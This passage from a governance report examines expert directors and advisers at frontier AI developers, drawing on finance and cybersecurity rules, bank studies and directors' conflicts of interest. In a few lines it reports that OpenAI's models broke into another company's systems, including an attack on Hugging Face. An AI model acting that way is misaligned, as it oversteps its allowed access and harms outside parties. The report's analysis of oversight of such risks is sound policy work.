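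Publishing such reports is also harder for AI companies. BP could publish details of overtime and overdue tasks without helping anyone attack a refinery, but a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone build one. The directors should get everything, while the public could get the adviser's conclusions with a note of what the company removed and whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR negotiated at Anthropic.

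Finally, somebody on the board has to understand the advice. A generalist can act on "do not release this model", but the adviser will more often say that the tests were mostly sound, with some weaknesses that may or may not matter. The directors then have to decide whether to delay the release, and an executive will probably argue that the weaknesses are minor.

The table compares the BP arrangement with the nearest known equivalents at AI developers.

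| Arrangement | Who chooses the adviser | Direct line to directors | Public reports | Outside directors able to judge the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP's refinery expert, up to the blowout | The board | Yes | Yes, every year | None with a background in refining and process safety |
| Cybersecurity specialists whom OpenAI's safety committee planned to consult | The company | Yes | None known | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, though security is not their main field |
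| METR at Anthropic | The company, though the trustees must approve the reviewer if they request a review | None known | Yes, some with heavy redactions | None |
| Any adviser Alphabet's risk committee hires | The committee | Yes | Not required | None on the committee |

None of these arrangements at AI developers meets every condition. Alphabet's committee has the best formal powers, but it isn't known to have hired anyone to examine a model. METR has the best access to evidence, but Anthropic can end it. OpenAI has two outside directors who could understand a critical report on its evaluations, but no known independent adviser whose job is to write one. OpenAI could hire one for fairly little money, and Anthropic could let METR brief the directors without executives present, also for fairly little money.

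### An adviser without a vote

Directors can disregard an adviser's report and approve a release anyway. BP disregarded such warnings for years before 2005, as its own auditors kept finding the same overdue valves. An expert director is harder to ignore because that person is present for the decision and has a vote.

The usual reply is that a written warning makes it risky to ignore the adviser. The pension funds' lawsuit against BP gives this some support. It covered investors who had bought BP's shares from 16 January 2007, the day the Baker panel published its report. The funds used the panel's criticisms to argue that BP's leaders knew about the company's safety problems, and said the company lost more than $91 billion in market value in the weeks after the blowout. These were allegations by investors seeking compensation, but they show how readily lawyers will use an old warning after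 a disaster.

In Delaware, a written warning could also help shareholders who sue directors under the Caremark duty, though probably not if the board had discussed the warning before releasing the model. Directors who expected the warning to become public might worry more about their reputations than about a lawsuit.

A penalty is little comfort after a catastrophe. The prospect of one may also lead executives to ask the adviser to give bad news by telephone, to avoid a written record. The board could prevent this by requiring a written opinion before every major release. If the directors went ahead against the adviser's recommendation, they would have to record their reasons and who voted for the release. The adviser still couldn't stop them, but neither could a lone expert director, and either might persuade a director who didn't want to sign those reasons.

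## Rules and studies on expert directors in finance and cybersecurity

The US Chemical Safety Board could only recommend that BP appoint an expert director, and BP hired an adviser instead. Lawmakers have gone further in finance. Companies listed in the United States must disclose whether they have a financial expert on the audit committee, and the directors of an EU bank must collectively understand its main risks. In 2022 the SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed requiring companies to disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, but it dropped the proposal a year later. Cybersecurity is probably the closest of these subjects to frontier AI, because it is technical and changes quickly, and few directors know much about it.

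### A financial expert, or an explanation

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The SEC (2003) rule implementing Section 407 of the act requires a company to disclose every year whether it has at least one "audit committee financial expert". A company that has one must name that person and say whether they are independent of management. A company that has none must explain why, but the rule doesn't require it to appoint one.

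The definition of an expert drew more comment than any other part of the proposal. The SEC first wanted someone who had personally prepared or audited accounts. Companies replied that they would struggle to find such people, and a few said they didn't need one because a committee can hire an accountant. Under the final definition, the expert must understand accounting principles, financial statements, internal controls and what an audit committee does. The expert must also be able to assess how a company applies accounting principles to its estimates, and have experience with accounts about as complex as the company's. Experience of analysing accounts, or of closely supervising the people who prepare them, is enough. Many investors and bankers therefore qualify, but a chief executive doesn't qualify automatically.

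Some commenters wanted a committee to count as expert if its members collectively had all these attributes. The SEC refused because Congress had written "at least one member". But it dropped a requirement for experience with estimates like the company's own, after hearing that in industries such as insurance, almost everyone with that experience might have ties to a competitor. A rule for AI developers would face the same shortage of experts without such ties.

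Commenters also feared that being named an expert would make a director easier to sue. The SEC therefore added a safe harbour, under which the designation does not add to that director's duties or reduce anyone else's. An AI rule could copy this, but a director who recognised a flawed test and voted yes anyway might still find it harder to claim good faith under Delaware law.

The disclosure rule seems to have worked, at least judging by what companies disclose. Few companies want to explain to investors why their audit committee has no financial expert. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, includes a check of 1,000 randomly chosen proxy statements, the documents companies send shareholders before a vote. Every company disclosed a financial expert, but fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise.

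Some of that success may be relabelling, since a broad definition lets a company designate a director it already has as its expert. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined share prices around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees before the rule took effect. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but didn't react to other kinds of financial expert. The study measured price changes over three days, which reflect what investors expected rather than how well the directors later oversaw the accounts. Still, the result suggests that directors who qualified only because the SEC widened the definition may have been less useful. An AI rule that counted anyone who had run or invested in an AI company would have the same problem on a larger scale.

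### What European banks' directors must know together

EU banking law requires a bank's directors to have enough collective knowledge, skills and experience to understand the bank's activities, including its main risks. Banks assess their own boards, but supervisors must also assess every member, so a board has to satisfy supervisors as well as investors.

ESMA and EBA (2026), the EU's securities and banking regulators, proposed new guidelines in February on how to apply this. The EBA says they will replace the 2021 guidelines. It aims to publish the final version by the end of February 2027, according to its *Public Hearing* (2026).

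The draft would generally apply the test of collective knowledge separately to the executives and to the directors who supervise them. A knowledgeable chief executive therefore couldn't make up for outside directors who lacked that knowledge. The draft would also require enough members with knowledge of each area to discuss it. A board with only one expert in an area might fail that test, with good reason, because nobody else could tell the other directors when the expert was wrong.

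All board members would need some understanding of the areas they don't handle themselves, and banks would have to pay for their training. These areas include information technology and security, which covers the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A European bank that uses a chatbot may soon need directors who collectively understand the rules on AI, although the company that built the chatbot has no such obligation.

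ESMA and EBA also want every director to show "independence of mind", which they treat as a pattern of behaviour. A director must be able to question executives, challenge their proposals and resist groupthink. Someone with no ties to the bank could still lack the courage to do this. The requirement is sensible, but independence of mind is hard to check from a CV. In the draft, ESMA and EBA tell banks to look at the person's past behaviour, particularly at the bank itself.

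A weakness of the European approach is that "adequate" and "sufficient" are vague, so a bank that wants to pass will tend to rate its directors generously. The American rule is cruder, but an outsider can at least see whether a company has named an expert.

### The cybersecurity rule that the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed that companies name any directors with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. The proposal, known as Item 407(j), didn't define expertise but listed things to consider, such as experience as a security officer, a degree or a certificate. It included a safe harbour like the one for financial experts. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023), the commissioners adopted a wider rule on cybersecurity in July 2023 by three votes to two, but left out Item 407(j).

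The proposal was weaker than section 407 in one respect. Digital Directors Network's *Petition for Rulemaking on the SEC Rule titled Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) quotes it as requiring a company to disclose its experts "if any", so a company with none apparently would not have had to say so or explain why.

Supporters told the SEC (2023) that investors needed the information to judge how well a company could manage the risk and to vote on directors. Opponents argued that cybersecurity doesn't differ in kind from the other risks directors oversee, and that because those risks change, a company should want directors who are good at overseeing risk in general. A board that added a specialist for every risk would soon be too large to hold a proper discussion. This is the best argument against the rule, but it is weaker for frontier AI developers, because their models are both their product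 and their main danger, while cybersecurity is only one of many serious risks for most companies.

Opponents also said there weren't enough specialists for every board, especially at smaller companies, and that recruiting from a small pool might make boards less diverse. There are so few frontier AI developers that they would need perhaps a dozen experts between them. One commenter feared that companies would pay for an expert director with money they should spend on their defences, which seems unlikely given how little one director costs. Another worry was that foreign governments might spy on the named experts. That is a real concern for anyone who knows a frontier model's weaknesses, but OpenAI has already named its expert directors.

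The SEC accepted the main objection. It said that managers design and run most cybersecurity processes, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee them effectively without specialist knowledge. It added that investors could make sound decisions from the other disclosures, and that a company would probably say so anyway if it thought an expert director was necessary. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), whose members would have faced pressure to make room for specialists, took a similar view. According to Inside Cybersecurity, it called rules on board composition in this area "regulatory overreach" and thought the expertise belonged in management.

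The SEC's job was to decide what investors need to know, so it is hard to say it was wrong about them. But its claim about generalist directors goes beyond what investors need to know, and in its explanation the SEC relied on what commenters had said and cited no supporting study.

In July 2025 a group of cybersecurity companies and associations asked the SEC to bring back Item 407(j). They argue that director expertise is "proven to reduce cybersecurity risk" and suggest that hackers would oppose the rule too. Most of the petitioners would benefit if boards took cybersecurity more seriously, and some of their members would presumably like to become directors. Their evidence comes largely from interviews about how boards behave, which can't show whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer attacks.

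According to Cullen and Dykman's *New York State Cybersecurity Regulation Expanded to Include New Requirements*, the boards of banks and insurers regulated by New York must have "sufficient understanding" of cybersecurity to oversee it, "which may include the use of advisors". This is a compromise that sets a standard for the board but lets it decide how to meet it. It would be a decent model for AI if someone checked whether the advisors worked for the board or for management.

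### What the AI rules require

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing its most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The board must monitor whether the people managing those risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Someone must also give the board or that body assurance that the company's risk management is adequate.

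None of this requires a director to know anything about AI. The same chapter does require the teams that evaluate models to combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge relevant to the particular danger, such as biology. A board could therefore receive a report written by competent people without having a director competent to read it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, but they can choose that governance themselves. The provision most useful to directors requires developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A similar rule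 at Boeing might have brought the factory manager's warning to the board before the first crash. Still, a quarter is a long time in this industry. OpenAI's warning signs began in May 2026, and by July its models had broken into another company's systems.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it sets no qualifications for directors. No frontier AI law in either state requires an expert on the board. The closest American equivalent is Boeing's settlement with its shareholders, which applied only to Boeing.

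The rules from finance and cybersecurity would treat the AI developers quite differently. The table imagines that each one applied to AI safety expertise.

| Rule | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 407: name an expert on the relevant committee or explain | Names Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano | Has to explain | Has to explain |
| Item 407(j): name any expert directors | Names both | Names Dario Amodei, its chief executive | Says nothing |
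| EU banking rule: outside directors know enough between them to discuss each main risk | Probably passes | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| New York's cybersecurity rule: sufficient understanding, with advisers if needed | Passes | Could argue that METR's reviews are enough | Would probably need an adviser |

The board of OpenAI's operating company, where Kolter and Christiano are only observers, would do no better than Alphabet's. Anthropic's result depends most on which rule is applied. It could satisfy Item 407(j) by naming its chief executive, so that rule would have provided little information about oversight.

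### Interviews with directors and security chiefs

*Inexpert Supervision* provides the most direct evidence on whether generalists can oversee a technical risk they don't understand. The researchers held 41 interviews with 38 people: 20 directors (five with cybersecurity expertise), 11 executives in charge of security, and seven consultants who advise boards.

The generalists mostly took the job seriously. Like the expert directors, they received regular reports, brought in consultants, took training courses and asked questions. But the researchers concluded that without expertise these efforts were "mostly symbolic". Generalists tended to ask how things were going, or whether an attack in the news could happen to their company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* quotes a consultant who thought a director's first question mattered less than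 "the second, and third, and fourth, and fifth".

This fits the invented case of the model that fails 20 times out of 20, where a generalist could memorise the questions but would struggle to judge the answers. A former Nasdaq director told the researchers that most boards can only "assess the credibility of the executives".

Some boards relied on the chief security officer to teach them about the risks, the goals of the security programme and even how to oversee it. The researchers call this circular governance, because the person being supervised sets the terms of the supervision. Security chiefs usually have little power inside a company, so the boards deferred because they knew too little to do otherwise, not because they were intimidated. Frontier developers seem at least as exposed to this problem, since the staff who test a model would be the natural people to teach directors what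 the tests mean.

Generalists were also less likely to worry that the security chief might be filtering out bad news, and less able to tell when it happened. The expert directors, the consultants and many of the security chiefs thought filtering was an important problem. Expert directors also did more work outside board meetings, such as talking regularly to the security chief or arguing for a larger budget.

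The researchers found participants through other participants, so the study's sample may lean towards people who know one another and think alike. It included only five expert directors, and they had a reason to say that boards need people like them, as did security chiefs who might like to become directors. Most importantly, the researchers collected descriptions of oversight and didn't compare how often hackers broke into companies with and without an expert director, so the generalists' oversight could have been shallow and still good enough.

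The generalists believed that general business experience and accepted good practice were sufficient, but their confidence isn't very reassuring. A person who couldn't detect a filtered report would probably believe this whether or not it was true.

### Do expert directors monitor better?

Statistical studies can cover far more companies, but they measure expertise from short biographies. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) examined independent directors of US companies who had worked in the same industry as the company they oversaw. When such a director sat on the audit committee, managers manipulated reported earnings less. Companies with more of these directors on the pay committee gave their chief executives less excess pay. Companies with more of them on the full board had a closer link between poor performance and the chief executive's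 departure.

The pattern is convincing because each benefit appears where the directors had the relevant job, as one would expect if knowing an industry helps directors see through excuses. But the experts may not have caused the improvement, because companies and directors choose each other. A well-run company may attract experts and also manipulate its earnings less. Earnings and pay are also much easier to measure than the danger of a new product.

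*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids part of this problem by comparing companies that had to add outside directors under new rules after the Enron scandal with companies that already had enough to comply. The first group hadn't simply chosen to add directors because business was going well or badly, so the comparison gives a better estimate of the new directors' effect.

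Adding outside directors improved performance when outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened it when they couldn't. The study measured this difficulty by how many stock analysts followed the company and by how much their profit forecasts differed from one another or from actual profits. Outside directors who can't learn what is going on may still take up managers' time and vote on decisions they don't understand.

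This finding complicates the usual advice to fill boards with independent people. A frontier model is hard to learn about, and its developer keeps much of the evidence secret, so a board of intelligent generalists could do worse than their CVs suggest. A company can make the job easier by appointing outsiders who already know the subject, or by giving ordinary outsiders better information, for example through an adviser who works only for them. The study measured profits and share prices, so it provides no direct evidence about safety. The number of analysts covering a company is also a poor guide to how hard it is to judge a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities.

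In *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019), Weill, Apel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used machine learning to search directors' biographies and other material for signs that they understood digital business. Among US-listed companies with revenue above $1 billion, 24% had a digitally savvy board, and these companies grew faster and earned higher returns. It seemed to take three savvy directors to make a difference, which agrees with the European regulators' view that a board needs enough knowledgeable people to hold a discussion.

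In a 2025 update, MIT's Center for Information Systems Research added AI to the test, and 26% of boards passed. Their companies' return on equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' money, was 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies' was 3.8 points below it. Each figure follows from the other, because the differences from the average have to balance (26% of 10.9 is about the same as 74% of 3.8).

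A gap of nearly 15 points is far too large to credit to three directors. Profitable companies that already use technology well probably attract such directors and have more use for them. Even if the directors caused the profits, a board that helps a company make money from AI may be no better at noticing a dangerous model. Meta's board has several technology founders and would very likely count as savvy, despite its lack of technical and safety expertise in AI.

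### German banks and American banks

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 comes closer to testing whether expert directors help in a disaster. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) studied the supervisory boards of the 29 largest German banks, which oversee the banks' executives and include none of them. They scored the biographies of 593 board members on 14 indicators of education, finance experience and management experience, then compared the scores with each bank's losses.

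Banks with less competent boards lost more. Board members at state-owned banks, many of them politicians, had much less financial experience than those at private banks. Several state-owned banks had bought large amounts of securities tied to risky American mortgages. A board of local politicians may have approved these purchases because the securities had good credit ratings and the managers seemed competent.

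But the sample is only 29 banks, so a simple correlation has to be above about 0.37 to pass the usual 5% test, and one that just passed would explain only about 13% of the variation in losses. State ownership also makes the result harder to interpret, because state-owned banks had problems besides their boards. Many had borrowed heavily before state guarantees for new debt ended in 2005, and they needed somewhere to invest the money. Better directors might have refused to buy American mortgages, or they might have bought other assets that also lost money.

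Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*. Among US bank holding companies, those with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, as measured by either their balance sheets or their share prices. They did slightly better than other banks before the crisis and clearly worse during it.

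The study explains the result by suggesting that the experts supported more risk because it seemed good for shareholders at the time. It also tested whether reckless chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, and found that powerful chief executives did not account for the result. This is again a correlation, and banks that intended to take more complicated risks may have recruited directors who could understand them.

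### Why both results can be true

A simple invented bank shows how. Its shareholders have put in $10 million, and the rest of its money comes from depositors and lenders. Ordinary loans would earn a certain profit of $5 million. A package of mortgage securities has a 90% chance of earning $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million. Counting everyone's money, the expected result of buying the securities is:

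0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −$1 million

The shareholders can't lose more than the $10 million they put in. For them the expected result is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8 million

Two directors who understand the securities perfectly should decide differently if one cares only about shareholders and the other cares about everyone. The first should buy them, because $8 million is more than $5 million, and the second should refuse.

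A director who doesn't understand the securities might trust the managers, think a loss is almost impossible and approve the purchase. This may have happened on the weaker German boards, where an expert would have reduced the losses by seeing the danger. Another such director might refuse to buy what nobody can explain in plain language. On a board of such cautious directors, an expert could increase the risk by explaining the securities well enough to make the others comfortable.

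So expertise improves a board's understanding of a risk, and directors' incentives then influence what they do about it. The two studies also compared different ranges of knowledge. Some of the German directors knew very little about finance, while most American bank boards had at least some expertise and differed in how much. Adding a first expert to a board may well prevent more blunders than adding a fifth.

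The expert's role probably matters too. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at US bank holding companies. It included the chief risk officer's seniority and whether the board's risk committee was active and had experienced members. Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans and did better during it. Because the index combines several factors, it doesn't show how much the committee's experience contributed. But the results suggest that banking expertise helps more when someone has the specific job of limiting risk and enough standing to do it.

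### From banks to AI developers

The hypothetical bank's problem is worse for an AI developer. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the harm could be thousands of times the company's value, but its shareholders would lose only their shares. A director who understood the model perfectly but thought only of shareholders might approve a release that was terrible for everyone else. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation addresses this, as does OpenAI's commitment to the attorneys general that its directors will consider only its mission on safety issues. Neither makes directors more expert, but the American bank study implies that these measures could matter as much as another expert.

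The financial experts in that study were closer to engineers who make models more capable than to safety experts. They had mostly worked in finance, which doesn't in itself incline a person to oppose risky decisions. People who choose a career in alignment research, as Christiano did, usually worry about the risks already. The findings on American banks therefore don't support predicting that he will make OpenAI take more risks. A bank's risk managers are a closer comparison, though they, unlike alignment researchers, could point to past losses on similar loans.

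The numbers from banking don't transfer at all to frontier AI developers, and nobody can estimate the effect of an expert director there. Hau and Thum compared 29 banks that had gone through the same crisis, after accountants had added up the losses. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and only one has an outside director with safety expertise on its safety committee. There has also been no AI catastrophe that would allow a comparison, and if there were one, it might be too late to learn from it.

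Smaller events would make a better test. Researchers could count how often each board delayed a release, how many dangerous incidents occurred during testing and how soon the directors heard about them. A board with an expert might report more incidents simply because it finds more, so researchers would have to interpret the counts carefully. Most of these figures are secret, so this research can't be done at present.

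## When AI expertise comes with ties to the industry

Frontier developers would need perhaps a dozen expert directors between them, but even that many may be hard to find if they must have no ties to the industry. People mostly learn to test frontier models at the companies that build them, or at organisations that receive payment or model access from those companies. An expert who joins a board therefore tends to have industry ties, such as a former employer, a start-up or close friends at a rival.

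A director listed as independent in a company's filings can still have ties to the industry. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) reports that companies must tell US shareholders about large transactions with a director's other businesses, but not about rivals the director has funded. Marc Andreessen is an independent director of Meta, although by 2023 his investment firm had invested in OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI, which all competed with Meta's AI products. John Doerr, an independent director of Alphabet, chaired a firm that had invested in a competitor of Google's cloud business.

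The table lists seven OpenAI directors, past and present, and one Anthropic trustee.

| Person | Expertise | Tie | How it was handled | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | AI risk and grant-making | Engaged to Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic | Disclosure; he had left by 2023 | A director who pushed for alignment research |
| Reid Hoffman | Business and boards | Co-founder of Inflection AI, a rival | He left in March 2023 | The board's most experienced company director |
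| Shivon Zilis | Investing in AI | Elon Musk | Other directors wanted her out, but she stayed until 2023 | Doubt about whether board discussions were private |
| Adam D'Angelo | Software | His company's chatbot service, Poe | Recusal when appropriate | His advice on whatever he sits out |
| Helen Toner | AI policy | A research job that included comparing OpenAI with Anthropic | Altman tried to remove her; she left after the crisis | The board's only AI policy researcher |
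| Zico Kolter | Machine-learning safety | Co-founder of Gray Swan, which sells to OpenAI | Disclosure | Doubt about his neutrality on some tests |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment and model testing | Past roles at OpenAI and Anthropic; a current government post | Recusal in the government post | The government's use of him as an evaluator |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | A job offer from Anthropic | He left the trust to take it | A trustee, after about seven months |

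### Partners and housemates

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, which is often for an outside director.

Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were then researchers at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy, a donor to OpenAI, disclosed these ties. It also disclosed that both researchers were its technical advisers, and that it had relied largely on its advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations of its kind.

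At first these ties could have made Karnofsky too gentle with OpenAI's researchers. After the Amodeis left and co-founded Anthropic, the same ties connected him to a competitor. A board that checks for conflicts only when it appoints someone would miss a change like this.

Shivon Zilis's tie to Elon Musk was harder to manage because the other directors didn't know about all of it. She worked for his companies and had long carried messages between him and OpenAI's other founders. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that when Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". She became a director in 2020 and had twins by Musk in 2021. They had agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and she did not tell the board. Greg Brockman learned of it from the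 press. He testified that other directors wanted to remove her, but that he and Sam Altman voted to let her stay.

OpenAI's lawyers tried to portray Zilis to the jury as Musk's informant. She denied that passing him information was part of her job as a director, and her voting record gives her some support. She approved large deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, although OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was one of Musk's main complaints. But the main worry was that she would pass information to Musk, and recusing herself from some decisions would not have stopped her from repeating what she heard in the others.

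### A rival, a customer and a critic

Hoffman said he was leaving OpenAI's board to avoid conflicts of interest, because his investment firm was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools (Malay Mail, 2023). According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), Altman had insisted that he leave. Hoffman was unhappy about this and played down his role at Inflection. Microsoft was more relaxed and kept him on its board, although Inflection's assistant competed with Microsoft's own.

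Semafor argued that a start-up is better off with a board that appears conflicted than with an inexperienced one. Hoffman had little to gain from harming OpenAI, and he knew how to handle a dispute with management. He might have had the stature to prevent Altman's firing. OpenAI's board badly needed that kind of experience in November 2023, but Semafor was writing two days after the firing, when Hoffman looked especially valuable in hindsight.

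D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which gives users access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. In April 2023, Altman cited a conflict of interest as a reason for D'Angelo to leave the board. In November, after D'Angelo had helped negotiate Altman's return, Altman wrote that D'Angelo had "always been very clear with me and the Board about the potential conflict". Altman added that D'Angelo had recused himself when appropriate and offered to resign if the board thought it necessary. D'Angelo still sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), according to Inside Philanthropy.

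Poe may have changed somewhat between April and November, but Altman's need for D'Angelo changed more. A chief executive shouldn't decide which directors have conflicts of interest, because almost every expert has some tie that could be used to justify removing them.

Toner's case shows this most clearly, because her paper gave her no obvious financial interest in Anthropic. Altman tried to remove her after it appeared, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever calls publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and says he supported her removal at least at one point. A director owes the company loyalty, and publicly praising a competitor seems at odds with that duty. But a researcher who stops publishing criticism after joining a board loses some independence.

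OpenAI's lawyer also tried to connect Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy. Toner had once been associated with it, and Karnofsky, who had run it, was married to Anthropic's president. A rule that excluded people for ties this indirect would exclude nearly everyone who works on AI safety. The merger talks are better grounds for concern. Sutskever recalled that Toner told the board about Anthropic's proposal and was the most supportive of it, though he didn't know which side had made contact first. Someone who sincerely thought Anthropic was the safer company might have done the same, but the paper made it harder for anyone at OpenAI to see her as neutral.

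### Kolter's company and OpenAI's tests

When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, the company disclosed that he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up that tests and protects AI models, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. By May 2026, Gray Swan was calling him its co-founder and chief scientist. According to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the start-up had just raised $40 million, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used its products. Eleven recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and behaviour, cited its work.

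Developers use Gray Swan's benchmarks when they test models before release, so the head of the SSC may have to judge evidence his own company helped produce. He also has a reason not to annoy a customer. The conflict could also push him towards caution, because a committee that demands more test attacks on a model creates more work for companies like Gray Swan.

The SSC has requested delays under Kolter, which doesn't look like protecting a customer. Through his company, he also sees how other developers' safeguards fail, which a professor without industry ties might not see. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by having another director decide whether to buy from Gray Swan and by asking someone else to check its results. Kolter could also sell his stake, as his co-founder Dan Hendrycks chose to.

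### Christiano's ties to almost everyone

Christiano has past ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the main organisation that reviews them both. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, and in August 2026 it published the first independent findings on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). He gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust in 2024 to work for the US government. Because he has friends and former colleagues at all three organisations, it is hard to predict whom he would favour.

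Replying to readers of his statement on the forum LessWrong, Christiano said that he holds no OpenAI shares and held none when he joined the government. He also confirmed that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he signed its standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company. He had not discussed the agreement publicly before. He disagreed with one reader's account of what it meant in law and in practice.

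One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, over Christiano's appointment, believing that joining OpenAI committed him not to discuss AI companies honestly. This was a reasonable worry in September, but his conduct since is fairly good evidence against it. In November he said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, and that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, having estimated the risk of losing control at 4% two months earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano stressed he was speaking as a private citizen. Outsiders still can't know what he would have said without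 a board seat.

Christiano's appointment gave OpenAI an expert director, but most of the downside fell on the government, which lost an evaluator. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for dangers to national security. The OpenAI Foundation says that he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The wide recusal makes sense, because a director of OpenAI shouldn't test its rivals' models for the government either. But the government first hired him to design and run such tests, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. OpenAI says that CAISI had also been testing OpenAI's models for more than a year.

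### From trustee to executive

Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment to the Long-Term Benefit Trust on 21 January 2026. He was a former justice of California's Supreme Court and had co-led the state's working group on frontier AI, so his expertise was in law and policy. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Anthropic said he had stepped down from the trust to join the company, and he was right to resign first. The months before he resigned are harder to defend, because trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the prospect of an executive's salary is something like one. It isn't public when he and Anthropic began discussing the job, and nothing suggests that the prospect of it affected any decision he made as a trustee. But future trustees now know that the company they oversee might hire them. Anthropic could fix this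 by making trustees wait two years after leaving the trust before taking a job there. The trust could do without any candidates who were put off by this rule because they hoped to work at Anthropic.

### How many experts have no ties?

The strictest test would admit only people who have evaluated frontier models and have no equity in, job at, grant from or close relation at a developer. Evaluators don't keep a public register, so the figures below are guesses about each step.

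| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the developers who have seriously tested frontier models for danger | 200 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share with no equity in a developer and no pay from one | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those with no grant from a developer or its main backers | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of those with no close relation at a developer | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Evaluators without ties | 12 | 105 | 756 |
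| Share of those senior enough for a board | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those free and willing to serve | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Candidates | 0 | 5 | 91 |

The middle guess of five people is fewer than the dozen or so the developers would need. The range is very wide because it comes from multiplying six uncertain numbers, but its ends are unlikely because all the low guesses or all the high ones would have to be right. The calculation also treats the ties as unrelated. Someone with shares in a developer probably has friends there too, so the number of people with no ties may be higher than estimated.

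The starting figure of 500 is the easiest to dispute. It looks far too low given that, according to Link, more than 15,000 people have attacked AI models in Gray Swan's contests. But tricking a model into breaking its rules is much easier than designing a test of whether it could help build a weapon, or judging the quality of someone else's test.

There is better evidence that the field is closely connected. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all supported the same contest for attacking AI agents, with the British and US government institutes as judges, according to Gray Swan (2025). CAISI later published research with Gray Swan, the British institute and several developers, NIST says. This means that many evaluators know the people they evaluate, though it doesn't show that any particular official took a developer's money.

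Grants are harder to trace than jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that people who shaped the Biden White House's AI policy had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Whether such an indirect link should count is debatable, and ignoring grants altogether would double the middle guess to about ten.

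### Four views of the trade-off

David Berger, a veteran Silicon Valley lawyer, makes a case for putting experts first. He told Meyer that companies often invite people onto their boards because they know the industry well. A company must then decide whether the risk justifies losing that knowledge, and whether it trusts the person not to misuse what they learn. Other directors can also take a known tie into account, but a board of generalists may not realise what it has failed to understand.

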